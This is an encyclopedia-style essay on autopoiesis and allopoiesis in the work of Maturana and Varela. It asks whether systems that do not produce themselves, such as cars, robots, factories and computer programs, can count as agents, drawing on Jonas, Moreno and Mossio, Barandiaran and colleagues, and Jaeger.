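# Allopoietic agency: can a system act without producing itself?

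## What are self-producing and other-producing systems?

Autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making", is an organization in which a network of processes produces its own components and boundary. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemistry produces the enzymes and membrane it needs to continue. Allopoiesis, or "other-making", is an organization in which a system produces something other than itself. A car factory, for example, makes cars, while other firms build and repair its machines. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced both terms in the early 1970s as part of a theory of what makes living things alive.

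Agency is the capacity to act, not merely to have effects. A dog that digs under a fence is acting, but a stone that rolls downhill and breaks the fence is not. Philosophers and biologists disagree about what makes the difference. One influential answer is that acting requires self-production, because only a system that makes and sustains itself has anything at stake in what happens to it. If so, robots and computer programs, which people build and repair, never act. This answer rules out "allopoietic agency", which is action by a system that does not produce itself. The phrase is rare, and most of the debate uses the terms "minimal agency", "biological autonomy" and "artificial agency".

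### The definition, and a cell that meets it

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) starts from the homeostatic machine, which keeps some quantity constant or within limits. A thermostat, together with its heater and the room, does this for temperature. An autopoietic machine is also homeostatic, but it keeps its own organization constant, which is the set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is.

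Such a machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components, and the components must do two things:

- *Production:* by interacting, they continually regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
- *Boundary:* they make the network a distinct thing in space, with an edge between it and its surroundings.

In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) had already described the loop by which a cell meets the production condition. The cell breaks down food molecules, which releases energy, and uses that energy to join small molecules into large ones, including proteins and nucleic acids. Some of the proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Both the breaking down and the joining depend on enzymes, so metabolism makes the enzymes it needs. No step comes first, because every cell alive today got a running loop from a parent cell.

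The boundary condition concerns the membrane, a thin skin around the cell that assembles from fats and proteins made by the same chemistry. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough to react, and it lets only some substances in or out. If it tears beyond repair, the contents drift apart and the reactions stop, including those that make new membrane.

Maturana and Varela also sort the cell's work into relations of constitution (what lies next to what), specificity (exactly which molecules the cell makes) and order (in what sequence and how fast things happen). They allow that, roughly, proteins account for constitution, nucleic acids such as DNA for specificity, and the small molecules of metabolism for order. But they warn that this division distorts, because specification also occurs wherever an enzyme acts on a particular target or the membrane admits one substance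 and blocks another. They see DNA as one more component that the cell makes and uses, and they reject talk of a genetic "code" or "program" as language borrowed from human design. Few molecular biologists would go that far, but the point about production doesn't depend on it, since DNA makes nothing on its own.

A self-producing system still depends on its surroundings. A cell has to import food and get rid of waste and heat, and Maturana and Varela count this material openness as necessary. But the cell does not import the working network that turns food into parts of the cell.

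Two systems that fall just short of the definition help clarify it. A crystal has a sharp edge and a regular order, but that order consists of the positions of its atoms in a lattice. No process inside the crystal makes those atoms or needs to keep running for the lattice to last. An autocatalytic reaction comes closer, because its product speeds up the reaction that made it. It fails the boundary condition, however, because the vessel determines where the reaction takes place and the reaction does not make the vessel.

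Maturana and Varela add that a system either is autopoietic or is not. In their view, an "almost autopoietic" system exists only in the description of someone who compares it with a real one. Oddly, this implies that a robot that made nine tenths of its own parts would be no more autopoietic than one that made none.

### Other-producing systems

Maturana and Varela use the car as an example of an allopoietic machine. Processes run in a car when someone drives it, but its pistons and doors are made elsewhere, by processes that do not depend on how the car is organized or whether it runs. A factory is an easier example because it has an obvious product. It turns steel and glass into cars, and no car becomes part of the press that stamped it. Both examples get awkward under closer inspection, but the basic contrast is clear enough.

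Maturana and Varela derive several other contrasts from that one. They call an autopoietic system autonomous because all its changes are subordinate to maintaining its organization. The changes in an allopoietic system are subordinate to making something else. A cell also produces its own boundary by building a membrane, whereas someone has to decide whether the loading dock, the power line and the night shift belong to a factory by stating what counts as an input and what as an output.

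Maturana and Varela say that, strictly, an autopoietic system has no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb it, and it compensates for them. This is the hardest part of the contrast to accept, because a cell plainly takes in sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, but their claim is about how to explain the system. An observer can predict a good deal by treating a cell as a device with inputs and outputs, but this leaves out how the cell makes itself.

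The same system can be described as both self-producing and other-producing. To a brewer, yeast is a component that converts sugar into alcohol, which makes it allopoietic, yet each yeast cell goes on producing itself exactly as it would on the skin of a grape. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (Whitaker, 1998), a lexicon of the theory, calls this an "allopoietic role", which an observer assigns when a system seems to serve some purpose beyond maintaining its own organization. Almost every organism plays such a role for somebody. A system that makes other things may or may not also make itself, so a debate about allopoietic agency has to use the narrower sense of the word, which covers only systems that make something else and do not make themselves.

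### Organization, structure and the word "machine"

The definition depends on a distinction between organization and structure. A system's organization is the set of relations among its components that makes it a system of a certain kind. Its structure is the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations among them. A cell replaces many of its molecules over its life, so its structure keeps changing while its organization stays the same. Just after a cell dies, nearly all of its molecules are still there, but the relations of production that made up its organization are gone, so what remains is a different kind of thing.

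The earliest texts do not use "structure" and "organization" consistently. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, point out that Varela and Maturana used "structure" in a 1972 paper for what they later called "organization". Maturana concedes in his introduction to the English edition of the book that the main essay does not distinguish the two terms with complete rigour.

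An organization consists of relations, so different materials can in principle realize the same one. Maturana and Varela state without qualification that the nature of a machine's components is irrelevant so long as they can enter into the required relations. On that reading, the definition does not restrict autopoiesis to carbon chemistry. Bich and Arnellos read the theory more narrowly. They argue that autopoiesis needs components that are unstable and transform one another, as molecules do. If they are right, a machine built of durable parts that keep their shape and operate only when instructed could not be autopoietic, however those parts were connected.

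Maturana and Varela's theory separates living things sharply from cars, but they had several reasons for calling both machines. The word rules out a vital force or any other principle foreign to physics. It also suggests the right kind of explanation, which for both a cell and a control plant depends on relations among processes and has little to do with the weight or material of the parts. The word also fits because living things run, as machines do.

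In their view, purpose is never part of a machine's organization, although most people would name it first if asked what a machine is. The purpose belongs to the observer who uses the machine or describes it in some wider setting. They apply this to both kinds of system and conclude that living systems are "purposeless". So the original theory does not support the idea that a cell has goals and a car has none. The people who now argue from self-production to agency had to add something to the theory and contradict it on this point.

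### Neighbouring ideas

Writers often use "autopoiesis" loosely for several conditions that come apart in real cases.

Self-organization is the rise of order from the interactions of many parts, with no outside plan for the result. A candle flame, for example, keeps a steady shape while gas streams through it, though nobody arranges the gas. Its heat even helps sustain it by melting and vaporizing the wax that it burns next. But the flame makes neither the wax nor the wick, and it builds nothing like a membrane to hold its reactions together. Such patterns last only while energy and matter flow through them, and physicists call them dissipative structures. The Observer (1993), an electronic newsletter on the theory, criticizes two writers on artificial intelligence for equating these structures with autopoietic systems, to which they are only partly comparable. Maturana disliked the word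 "self-organization" itself. By his definitions, a system whose organization changes becomes a different system, so no single system could organize itself.

Self-maintenance is activity by which a system helps to keep itself going, whether or not it makes its own parts. The flame does this, and so, to a small degree, does a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger. Every autopoietic system maintains itself, but many systems that help to maintain themselves are not autopoietic, and much of the dispute about machines concerns such systems.

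Self-replication, the making of a copy of oneself, is neither necessary nor sufficient for autopoiesis. A sterile mule cannot reproduce, but it produces itself for decades by growing, healing its wounds and replacing its blood and skin. Maturana concluded in 1970 that reproduction is not essential to the living organization. The later book gives the argument that a unit must exist before it can be reproduced, so reproduction cannot be part of what makes it alive. Conversely, a computer virus replicates without being autopoietic, using hardware and an operating system that it did not make.

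Maturana and Varela would not call that self-reproduction. They reserve the term for cases where the process that makes the offspring is coupled to the process by which the parent makes itself, as when a cell grows and divides. They call the repeated manufacture of one product replication, and the transfer of a pattern onto other material copying. Only autopoietic systems can self-reproduce under these definitions, but that follows from the wording and does not show that a machine could never build another machine like itself.

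Biological autonomy is the concept closest to autopoiesis, and it is defined in two ways. In Varela's 1979 definition, which Whitaker quotes, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another for their own generation and together mark the system off as a unit. An autopoietic system must also produce its components, so autopoiesis is the narrower concept. A nervous system might count as autonomous in Varela's sense because the activity of each nerve cell depends on the activity of others, though this activity does not produce nerve cells.

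In the other version, which is what "biological autonomy" means below, a system produces and maintains the constraints on which its own operation depends. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme channels a reaction or a blood vessel channels blood. Bich and Arnellos treat autopoiesis as one of a larger family of such theories, which includes the work of the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, the psychologist Jean Piaget and the embryologist Paul Weiss, who remarked that the right compounds in a bag are still not a cell. Bich and Arnellos defend autopoiesis against some of its critics, but they grant that Maturana and Varela left it too abstract and said too little about energy and about how an organism adapts as it interacts with its environment. That omission may be tolerable in a theory of life, but it is serious in a theory of agency, because any action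 would have to occur in those interactions.

### Where the terms come from

Immanuel Kant drew this contrast long before the terms existed, when he compared an organism with a watch in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or make other watches. In an organism, the parts produce one another, and each exists both by means of the rest and for their sake. Kant called such a being a natural purpose. He thought people have to judge organisms as if they were purposive, but he did not think this proved that a purpose was at work in nature.

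Maturana came to the subject in the 1960s, when his medical students in Santiago kept asking what has stayed the same in living systems since they first appeared. He tried listing features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but could not tell when a list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was. In his lectures he began to distinguish "self-referred" systems, which one can characterize without mentioning anything else, from "allo-referred" systems, which make sense only in a context.

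He soon applied this to computers. In a 1970 paper that The Observer quotes, he wrote that computers and living systems work on the same principles but differ in their reference, since what counts as relevant in a computer's functioning depends on "how they satisfy the desires of their maker". He called this "alloreferential", a term the newsletter identifies as the forerunner of "allopoietic". The remark is short, and he offered little argument for it. It concerns where a machine's standards come from, not who manufactures its parts, and much of the later debate is about whether those two questions have the same answer.

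The word "autopoiesis" followed soon after. Maturana and Varela had been using the phrase "circular organization" but were unhappy with it. By Maturana's account, the new word came from a conversation with his friend José Bulnes about Bulnes's essay on Don Quixote, who has to choose between the path of arms (*praxis*, or action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, or production). Maturana took *poiesis* and added the Greek prefix for "self". The book came out in Chile in 1972 as *De Máquinas y Seres Vivos* ("On Machines and Living Beings"), and the 1980 English edition also included *Biology of Cognition*.

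There are three possible answers to whether a system can act without producing itself. The first is that acting on the world requires self-production, in which case a bacterium that swims towards sugar acts and no existing robot does. The second is that self-maintenance is enough, so a robot that keeps its own battery charged might qualify. Maturana's definition of a cognitive system suggests this answer, because it describes a system that can act "with relevance to the maintenance of itself" and does not mention making parts, although he had living things in mind. The third is that acting requires neither, in which case a chess program that has no part in keeping its computer running still acts when it takes a bishop.

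## Are cars, robots and factories other-producing?

Cars, robots and factories all get their parts and most of their repairs from outside, and Maturana and Varela would call all three allopoietic. But they define the word by what a system makes, and a car, their own example, makes nothing. The example fits badly because the word covers both not producing oneself and producing something else, and a system can have the first property without the second.

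### The trouble with the car

After describing autopoietic machines, Maturana and Varela call all other machines allopoietic and add that these produce something different from themselves, "as in the car example". But the car example, a page earlier, makes a different point, that processes outside the car make its components. Maturana and Varela do not name anything that a car produces, either there or in the glossary.

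If effects count as products, a car could be said to produce transport, or at least heat and exhaust. By that standard, nearly everything has a product different from itself, because every working system affects its surroundings. Even a cell gives off heat and waste. Maturana and Varela also concede that the aim of a man-made machine usually shows in its product, "but not necessarily so", since people may build one merely for amusement.

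The slip matters because they base further claims on the product. They argue that an allopoietic machine is not autonomous, because its changes serve that product. They also argue that it lacks individuality, because it produces something other than itself, so its identity is determined by an observer and not by its own operation.

A weaker form of the claim about autonomy holds for a car. Its brake pads wear and its battery runs down, and these changes neither help make a product nor maintain the car. The car lacks autonomy in their sense because it does not maintain its own organization, regardless of whether it makes anything else.

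The claim about identity is too strong. A car is a solid object whose parts move together, so we can find its edges without specifying its inputs and outputs. Maturana and Varela accept something similar for a crystal, whose components "specify its unity" in physical space. But people have to decide whether the roof box and the charging cable count as parts of the car, or whether it is still the same car with a new engine, because nothing the car does settles these questions.

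Inputs and outputs also don't distinguish allopoietic machines, since one can divide even a cell into sub-machines with their own inputs and outputs, such as the mechanism that keeps some substance at a steady level. Maturana and Varela only warn that these sub-machines may not be the components that make up the cell's self-producing network.

### Two properties under one label

The word "allopoietic" combines the property of producing something other than oneself with that of being made and maintained by something else. The formal definition states the first property, while the car example illustrates the second.

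Later definitions mostly follow the output sense. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026), a paper on self-production in computing, also uses a car factory as an example and treats autopoiesis and allopoiesis as mutually exclusive. The *Allopoiesis* entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's online glossary includes a similar definition by Varela, with an assembly line as the example. It also includes one by the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, who defines allopoiesis as producing material things other than those needed for the production. He notes that an assembly line may make cars but does not make the machines on the line.

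Krippendorff's version is the most useful of these because it applies to processes. One can ask whether each process in a workshop makes something that goes back into the work, and the answer may differ between processes.

### Six cases

The two properties can combine in four ways, and six cases are enough to show all of them.

| Case | Who makes its parts? | Who repairs it? | What comes out? | Makes itself? | Makes something else? |
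|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | The bacterium, from food | The bacterium | Waste and, at division, a second bacterium | Yes | Only incidentally |
| Pancreatic cell | The cell, from nutrients in the blood | The cell | Insulin | Yes | Yes |
| Car | The car factory and its suppliers | Mechanics | Motion, heat and exhaust, but no product | No | No |
| Assembly robot | A robot manufacturer and its suppliers | Technicians | Welded car bodies | No | Yes |
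| Car factory | Builders and machine-tool firms | Maintenance staff and contractors | Cars | No | Yes |
| Machine shop | Mostly outside firms, but the shop makes some of its tools | Its machinists, partly with bought parts | Parts for customers and tools for itself | In part | Yes |

The bacterium is the clearest case of self-production because it continually remakes its own body, not because it multiplies. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) contrasts autopoietic systems with the self-copying machines that the mathematician John von Neumann described. Von Neumann's machine builds a separate copy of itself, and each machine keeps the same parts once assembled. Most of a cell's components decay quickly, so the cell has to keep replacing them. Krippendorff even classes biological reproduction as allopoietic, because offspring are materially distinct from the parent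 and occupy a different space. That description fits a cow and her calf better than a bacterium, which divides in two so that no parent remains.

The pancreatic cell makes both itself and something else. When blood sugar rises, it releases insulin, a hormone that prompts muscle and fat to take up sugar. It builds insulin with the same kind of protein-making machinery it uses to build and replace its own parts. So if "allopoietic" means only that a system makes something else, a system can be both autopoietic and allopoietic. *Autopoiesis in Creativity and Art* (2016) allows for such cases because it lets an autopoietic system generate other-producing systems as outputs, although an insulin molecule is not really such a system.

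The assembly robot and the car factory have both properties, which makes them better examples of allopoiesis than the car. The robot performs a single step and produces a car body with some new welds, while the factory produces a whole car.

The machine shop is the hardest case. If it uses its lathe, a machine that shapes metal by spinning it against a cutting tool, to make the parts of a second lathe, it gains a machine but the first lathe stays as worn as before. If the machinists instead make a new spindle for the first lathe, the product goes back into the means of production, and the shop is partly maintaining itself, though it still buys its motors, bearings and steel. Since Maturana and Varela allow no degrees of autopoiesis, they would have to class the shop as allopoietic, like the car. But the degrees are real, because if deliveries stopped, a shop that can make its own spindles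 would run longer than one that cannot.

Only the origin sense bears on whether acting requires self-production. If acting requires it, an assembly robot cannot act because it does not make itself, whether or not it makes anything else. A car is therefore as relevant to the dispute as a factory, even though it barely fits the definition of an allopoietic machine.

### Manufacture and design

The origin sense can refer to either designing a system or making its parts. Maturana and Varela have a separate word, heteropoiesis, for the domain of human design. Design is also central to Maturana's later essay *Metadesign* (1997), which describes machines as instruments of human design.

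Maturana argues that robots and organisms have much in common. What happens in either depends at each moment on its structure, and both fit their surroundings. But an engineer arranges a robot's parts to work in surroundings that people have also arranged. A welding robot, for instance, relies on a clamp that holds every car body in the same position. An organism fits its surroundings because its ancestors and their surroundings changed together over many generations. Robots lack this history, so Maturana calls them "ahistorical". He writes that this history, not autopoiesis, distinguishes living systems from robots, although in the next sentence he weakens this to "not only" autopoiesis.

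A designed system can also produce itself. Maturana and Varela say in their book that people could make living systems at will if the theory is right. If chemists assembled a working cell from scratch, the cell would be designed, but it would produce itself from then on. It would count as alive by the test of autopoiesis, but by Maturana's later test it would be classed with robots, at least until it had descendants.

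The later test is hard to accept as an account of what a system is now, since two cells with the same chemistry would behave alike whatever their ancestry. It also gives little support to the view that agency requires self-production. A robot that made all its own parts would still have begun as an engineer's design, so the test would still class it as a robot. Maturana adds that a robot with emotions and self-consciousness that behaved just as we do would still not be a human being, because of the history of its body. He may be right, but this leaves open whether the robot could act.

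### Where the system ends

The factory has no clear boundary, although the table treats every case as if it had one. If a car factory is only a building full of machines, it cannot keep itself going, because its presses wear out and nothing in the building replaces them. If it includes the workers, it can do many of its own repairs, but with spare parts from elsewhere. If it also includes the suppliers, the machine-tool firms and the power plants, most of the spare parts and electricity come from inside.

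If the system also includes the steelworks, the mines, the farms and the towns where the workers live, it makes nearly everything that car production depends on. The cars are no longer purely a product, since some of them carry workers and spare parts to the factory. The system now counts as close to self-producing rather than other-producing, although every machine works exactly as it did before.

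Maturana and Varela say that if the effects of a machine's output return through the environment and affect its input, one is really talking about a larger machine that includes the environment and the loop. A factory that sells cars and spends the money on repairs has such a loop, which runs through its customers, so by their rule whatever maintains itself here is larger than the factory.

In his preface to Maturana and Varela's book, the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer argued that any cohesive social institution, such as a firm, a hospital or a whole country, is autopoietic because it survives in a way that meets the criteria for autopoiesis and may change its whole appearance and apparent purpose in the process. Since Maturana and Varela equate autopoiesis in physical space with life, Beer accepted that such institutions are alive, though he admitted that this sounds odd. Tarride's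 *Human being* (2016) discusses both people and producing organizations as machines that are at once autopoietic and allopoietic, which would put a firm in the same class as a pancreatic cell.

The main text of the book contains a good reason to doubt Beer. A group of living things can look autopoietic because it depends on members that produce themselves. Maturana and Varela say it is a mistake to call the group autopoietic unless its own relations of production define it as a unit. A firm's workers digest food, heal and replace their cells, but the firm hires them rather than producing them. Beer's evidence that institutions survive great changes shows at most that they maintain themselves.

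The book leaves the question partly open, because the components that such a group produces need not be the living things that compose it. A defender of Beer could try to name other components that a firm makes and that in turn make the firm, but would also have to show that these components mark the firm's edge, as a membrane marks a cell's. A list of employees or a fence does not obviously do that.

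### Does closure pick out the right unit?

Choosing a smaller unit can change the classification, just as choosing a larger one can. A single enzyme inside a bacterium turns one substance into another but does not make itself, so taken alone it is other-producing. If the classification always depends on where someone sets the system's boundary, the contrast between cells and factories may seem subjective.

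The usual reply is that nobody chooses which parts depend on which. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) use the term "closure" for the way the constituents of a living system produce and maintain one another, and together the whole system. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) apply the term to constraints, which are closed when they depend on and help to maintain one another. They argue that closure determines the boundaries between interacting biological systems.

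One can apply the idea by picking a part and asking what maintains it, then what maintains that. In a bacterium, ribosomes assemble enzymes, and enzymes help make new ribosomes, so the chain soon returns to where it began. The bacterium's sugar comes from outside, but the cell uses it up, so the sugar is material passing through rather than a missing constraint. For a stamping press in a car factory, the chain leads to the outside firm that makes its dies, then to the maker of that firm's grinding machines, and does not return to any loop inside the factory. The factory alone is therefore not a closed unit, and this depends on what maintains its parts, not on the observer's preference.

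The pancreatic cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, but it also depends on blood vessels that the rest of the body maintains. It takes part in one loop inside itself and in another that runs through the whole animal, so closure may pick out more than one unit. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that symbioses and ecosystems might realize closure too, but they think it highly unlikely outside biology. An industrial economy is hard to classify as biological or non-biological because it consists of people as well as machines.

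Closure also depends partly on the observer. A constraint has to stay the same only for as long as the process it channels, so the observer has to choose a time scale. An enzyme acts as a fixed constraint during a single reaction but decays over a longer period. The observer also has to choose a level of detail. In a fine enough description, even a candle flame might have constraints that maintain one another, such as the current of rising air and the pool of melted wax around the wick. Closure gives a good reason to separate a bacterium from a factory building, but it is less decisive in cases between them.

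Whitaker quotes Varela's remark that autopoietic and allopoietic descriptions are complementary and depend on "the observer's needs", but observers have this choice mainly with systems that produce themselves. According to Maturana and Varela, such a system can serve as a component of a larger one, as yeast does in a brewery, provided that the events that disturb it are regular. Meals do this to the pancreatic cell by raising blood sugar several times a day, and the body gets insulin in return. In Maturana and Varela's account, an animal is a second-order self-producing system, and its cells have come to produce themselves in ways that serve the whole. But they also hold that some machines are intrinsically allopoietic, so describing a car differently would not make it a system that produces itself.

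The same limit applies to a robot in the enlarged factory. If the whole economy produced itself, the robot would be part of a self-producing system much as an enzyme is part of a cell, and an enzyme does not produce itself. So if acting requires self-production, widening the boundary might make the economy an agent, but it would not make the robot one.

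## Why might only self-producing systems act?

When an assembly robot makes a bad weld, the loss falls on the manufacturer, who has to repair or scrap the car. The robot carries on as before. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food starves. People who think that only self-producing systems act usually build on this difference, and their case comes to four steps:

1. An action can succeed or fail for the one who acts.
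2. This requires a norm of the system's own, meaning a standard of success that is not just a maker's or user's.
3. A norm is a system's own only if the system's existence depends on what it does.
4. Only self-producing systems meet this condition, because they are precarious: their parts and processes would decay without their continued activity.

If all four steps are true, a bacterium can act and an assembly robot cannot, no matter how well the robot does its job. The steps come from several authors, and some who contributed the early steps reject the last one.

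### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from the everyday idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. It draws three conditions for agency from this idea. A bacterium meets all three, but a falling stone does not.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so its boundaries don't depend on an observer's convenience. A desk, a lamp and some paper make up a workplace only because somebody groups them, whereas the processes by which a bacterium produces itself depend on one another whether or not anyone is looking. A stone is an intermediate case. Chemical bonds hold it together and give it a surface, but if it splits in the air, nothing it does settles whether it has lost a piece or become two stones. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar point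 about clocks and about planetary systems, which gravity holds together. They add that if every agent got its identity from an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is at least sometimes the source of its interactions with its environment. Energy use distinguishes a bacterium, which powers its own swimming, from a stone pulled by gravity. But a bird gliding towards a target seems to be acting even though the wind carries it. Statistical measures of influence also have difficulty distinguishing actions from other events. A dive into the sea and an accidental fall from the same cliff are physically almost identical once the person is in the air, but only the dive is an action.

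Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask what sets the conditions of the interaction. They write:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both. The equation for $p$ breaks this symmetry by describing how the system changes some of the conditions in $Q$ over some interval $T$. For example, a diver's legs push off from solid ground, which puts the diver in free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A bacterium affects how much sugar it meets by changing how often its flagella, the rotating threads that drive it, reverse direction.

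A falling stone does almost nothing comparable. A flat stone that tumbles changes its own air resistance, but one could describe this either as a change in $p$ or as part of the ordinary change in $S$. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that such choices are often up to the modeller, and they would like a more principled test. They require an agent to modulate its interactions systematically and repeatedly, but a tumbling stone might do this for as long as it falls. Excluding the stone therefore depends mostly on the last condition.

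*Normativity* means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm that arises from its own organization. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because they serve no goal. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, and a stone has no goal to miss, but a bacterium can fail. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025), which uses a rolling stone as its example of a passive system, describes how the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a drop in oxygen. In a warm flask full of air, the same response would prepare it for a drop that does not happen.

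A system has to meet all three conditions in the same interaction. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the cat is its source, so the kitten is not acting. The kitten would be acting if it crawled towards her. Under this definition, then, the same system can be an agent in one interaction and not in another.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organization that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. Such a network is an agent if it alters its interactions with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. This regulation must also involve the system as a whole, not a separate controller that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's state. They concede that this requirement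 leaves the status of reflexes unclear.

A living cell fits this description, but the description does not mention chemistry or the making of parts. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that agency need not be confined to living organisms, and that the processes could be patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits. They exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimizes a function someone else fixed. They therefore agree that an agent needs its own norms, and they trace those norms to self-maintenance, but they do not claim that only systems that make their own parts can have them.

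### Having a purpose and serving one

The distinction between owned and borrowed purposes owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that explaining goal-directed behaviour by feedback, as cybernetics does, confuses serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purpose of the crew that fired it, but the torpedo does not benefit from hitting the ship and is destroyed when it does.

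Jonas thought that metabolism distinguishes organisms from objects such as stones. A stone continues to exist if nothing happens to it, but an organism has to keep doing something to exist. In a 1968 essay that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, he concludes that continued existence is the organism's own goal, because it depends on the organism doing what has to be done.

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed this thought into a theory of organisms in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). Their organizational account rests on closure, meaning that the constraints in a living system maintain one another. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart alive. Pumping therefore helps explain why the heart is still there, which gives the heart a function without a designer. The sound of the heartbeat maintains nothing, so it has no function. The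 purpose of the whole organism is to maintain its own organization.

On this account, agency is the part of that organization that deals with the outside world. An organism acts when its functions control its interactions with its environment in ways that help maintain it. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane to keep its internal concentrations steady is a very simple case, and a foraging rabbit is a more familiar one. Closure alone is not enough for agency, since an ecosystem might be closed without acting on anything. Moreno and Mossio also expect a fully autonomous system to change its own organization when conditions change, so that it preserves its existence rather than a particular state.

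The account ties a system's norms to its survival because physics does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and a designer's wishes belong to the designer rather than the system. If a simple system has a norm of its own, the obvious source is its continued existence.

### The case against artificial agents

Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) applies this reasoning to computers. He argues that organisms manufacture themselves, so each has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep doing so. A computer program gets its instructions, its data, its objective and the machine it runs on from people. Jaeger grants that a program may select tasks without supervision, which is a degree of autonomy, but he holds that it always operates on behalf of someone else. He therefore considers "AI agent" a misnomer and prefers "algorithm".

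Jaeger adds two further differences. In a cell, DNA specifies the enzymes that read DNA, so a cell has no separate software and hardware. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms work in a small world that someone has defined for them. He uses these points mainly to argue that machines will not achieve general intelligence, and bases his case about agency on self-manufacture.

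Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production. Researchers have produced self-producing dynamics in cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules) and in formal languages whose operations can rewrite the rules of the program. But he argues that a program's instructions and computing environment stay fixed while it runs, whereas a living cell keeps rebuilding the constraints that channel its own chemistry. This is a difference in organization, so making a program larger would not remove it, and his argument about agency does not depend on how well programs perform.

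The weak point is the idea that a goal from outside cannot be the system's own, because organisms get goals from outside too. A dog inherits its taste for meat from its ancestors and learns to fetch from its owner. If chemists assembled a self-producing cell, its tendency to keep itself going would come from them. Jaeger therefore cannot rely on where a goal comes from, and has to say that the goal belongs to the cell because the cell's existence now depends on meeting it.

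Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of biology. They cite the French anatomist Xavier Bichat's observation that rocks and planets do not get ill. An organism can be ill only if there is a condition it ought to be in, and they argue that machines have no such condition of their own. They conclude that minimal agency occurs only in cells. A virus cannot do anything without a host cell, even though it seems to pursue its own preservation. When a machine seems to act, they attribute the agency to the people who created it.

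One argument that only self-producing systems can act is that, in the natural world, only living things show agency, norms and goals. But living things also differ from machines in other ways, including their materials and ancestry, so observing nature cannot show that self-production is the difference that makes them agents.

Soto and Sonnenschein also ask who would evaluate the success of an AI's actions, the supposed agent or its creator. But a bacterium presumably evaluates nothing, and if it can succeed, that is because something about it depends on the outcome. Asking who evaluates a machine's actions therefore does not settle whether anything about the machine could depend on the outcome in the same way.

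### Success by whose standard?

The claim that an action can succeed or fail "for the one who acts" can refer either to the agent's aims or to the agent's good. A smoker who manages to light a cigarette in the wind achieves his aim, but his action fails by the standard of his own good because smoking is bad for him.

The claim is plausible only if it concerns aims. Even then there are possible counterexamples, such as a man who drums his fingers on a table for no reason, though these may be marginal. The later claim that norms depend on existence concerns what is good for the system, so the argument needs to connect aims to benefits. Barandiaran and colleagues treat "norm" and "goal" as interchangeable in minimal cases. This matters little for a bacterium, since nobody credits it with aims apart from its needs, but people often have aims that conflict with their needs.

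Requiring a system to have a norm of its own may be too strict. A nurse can follow a protocol that a committee wrote, and she can fail by that standard. If one agent borrows its standard from another, the second agent must have got it from somewhere, so presumably not every standard can be borrowed. But this does not show that every agent must act on a standard of its own.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that a norm may originate in society if the individual internalizes it and success or failure has some effect on the individual. But we need to know what internalizing involves. A robot can store a standard that its engineers wrote and correct its movements when they fall short of it. If that does not count as internalizing, it must be because falling short makes no difference to the robot itself, so the argument again depends on survival.

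### Does survival make a norm?

Some animals act in ways that end their own lives. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because the barbed sting tears out of her body. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. These are among the clearest examples of purposeful behaviour in nature, yet they do nothing to help the animal survive.

In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, which counts the benefit to an animal's relatives as well as to its own offspring. He treats human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort and depends on the peculiar condition of human beings. Inclusive fitness may well explain why there are bees that sting. But it changes the source of the norm, because the sting then counts as a success for what it does for the bee's relatives rather than because the bee's own existence depends on it.

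Defenders of the organizational account also explain reproduction by treating parents and offspring as stages of one organization that continues across generations, so that spawning helps to maintain it. But then the thing whose existence depends on the action is no longer the individual that acts. White blood cells raise the same difficulty within a single body, since they maintain the body by fighting infections and many of them die doing so. If a white blood cell can act for the sake of a larger system, defenders of the account have to explain why a machine that protects its owners cannot.

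One reply is that the white blood cell is part of the body, while the machine is only a tool of its owners. This may be right, but it replaces the agent's own survival with membership of a self-producing system as the basis for agency.

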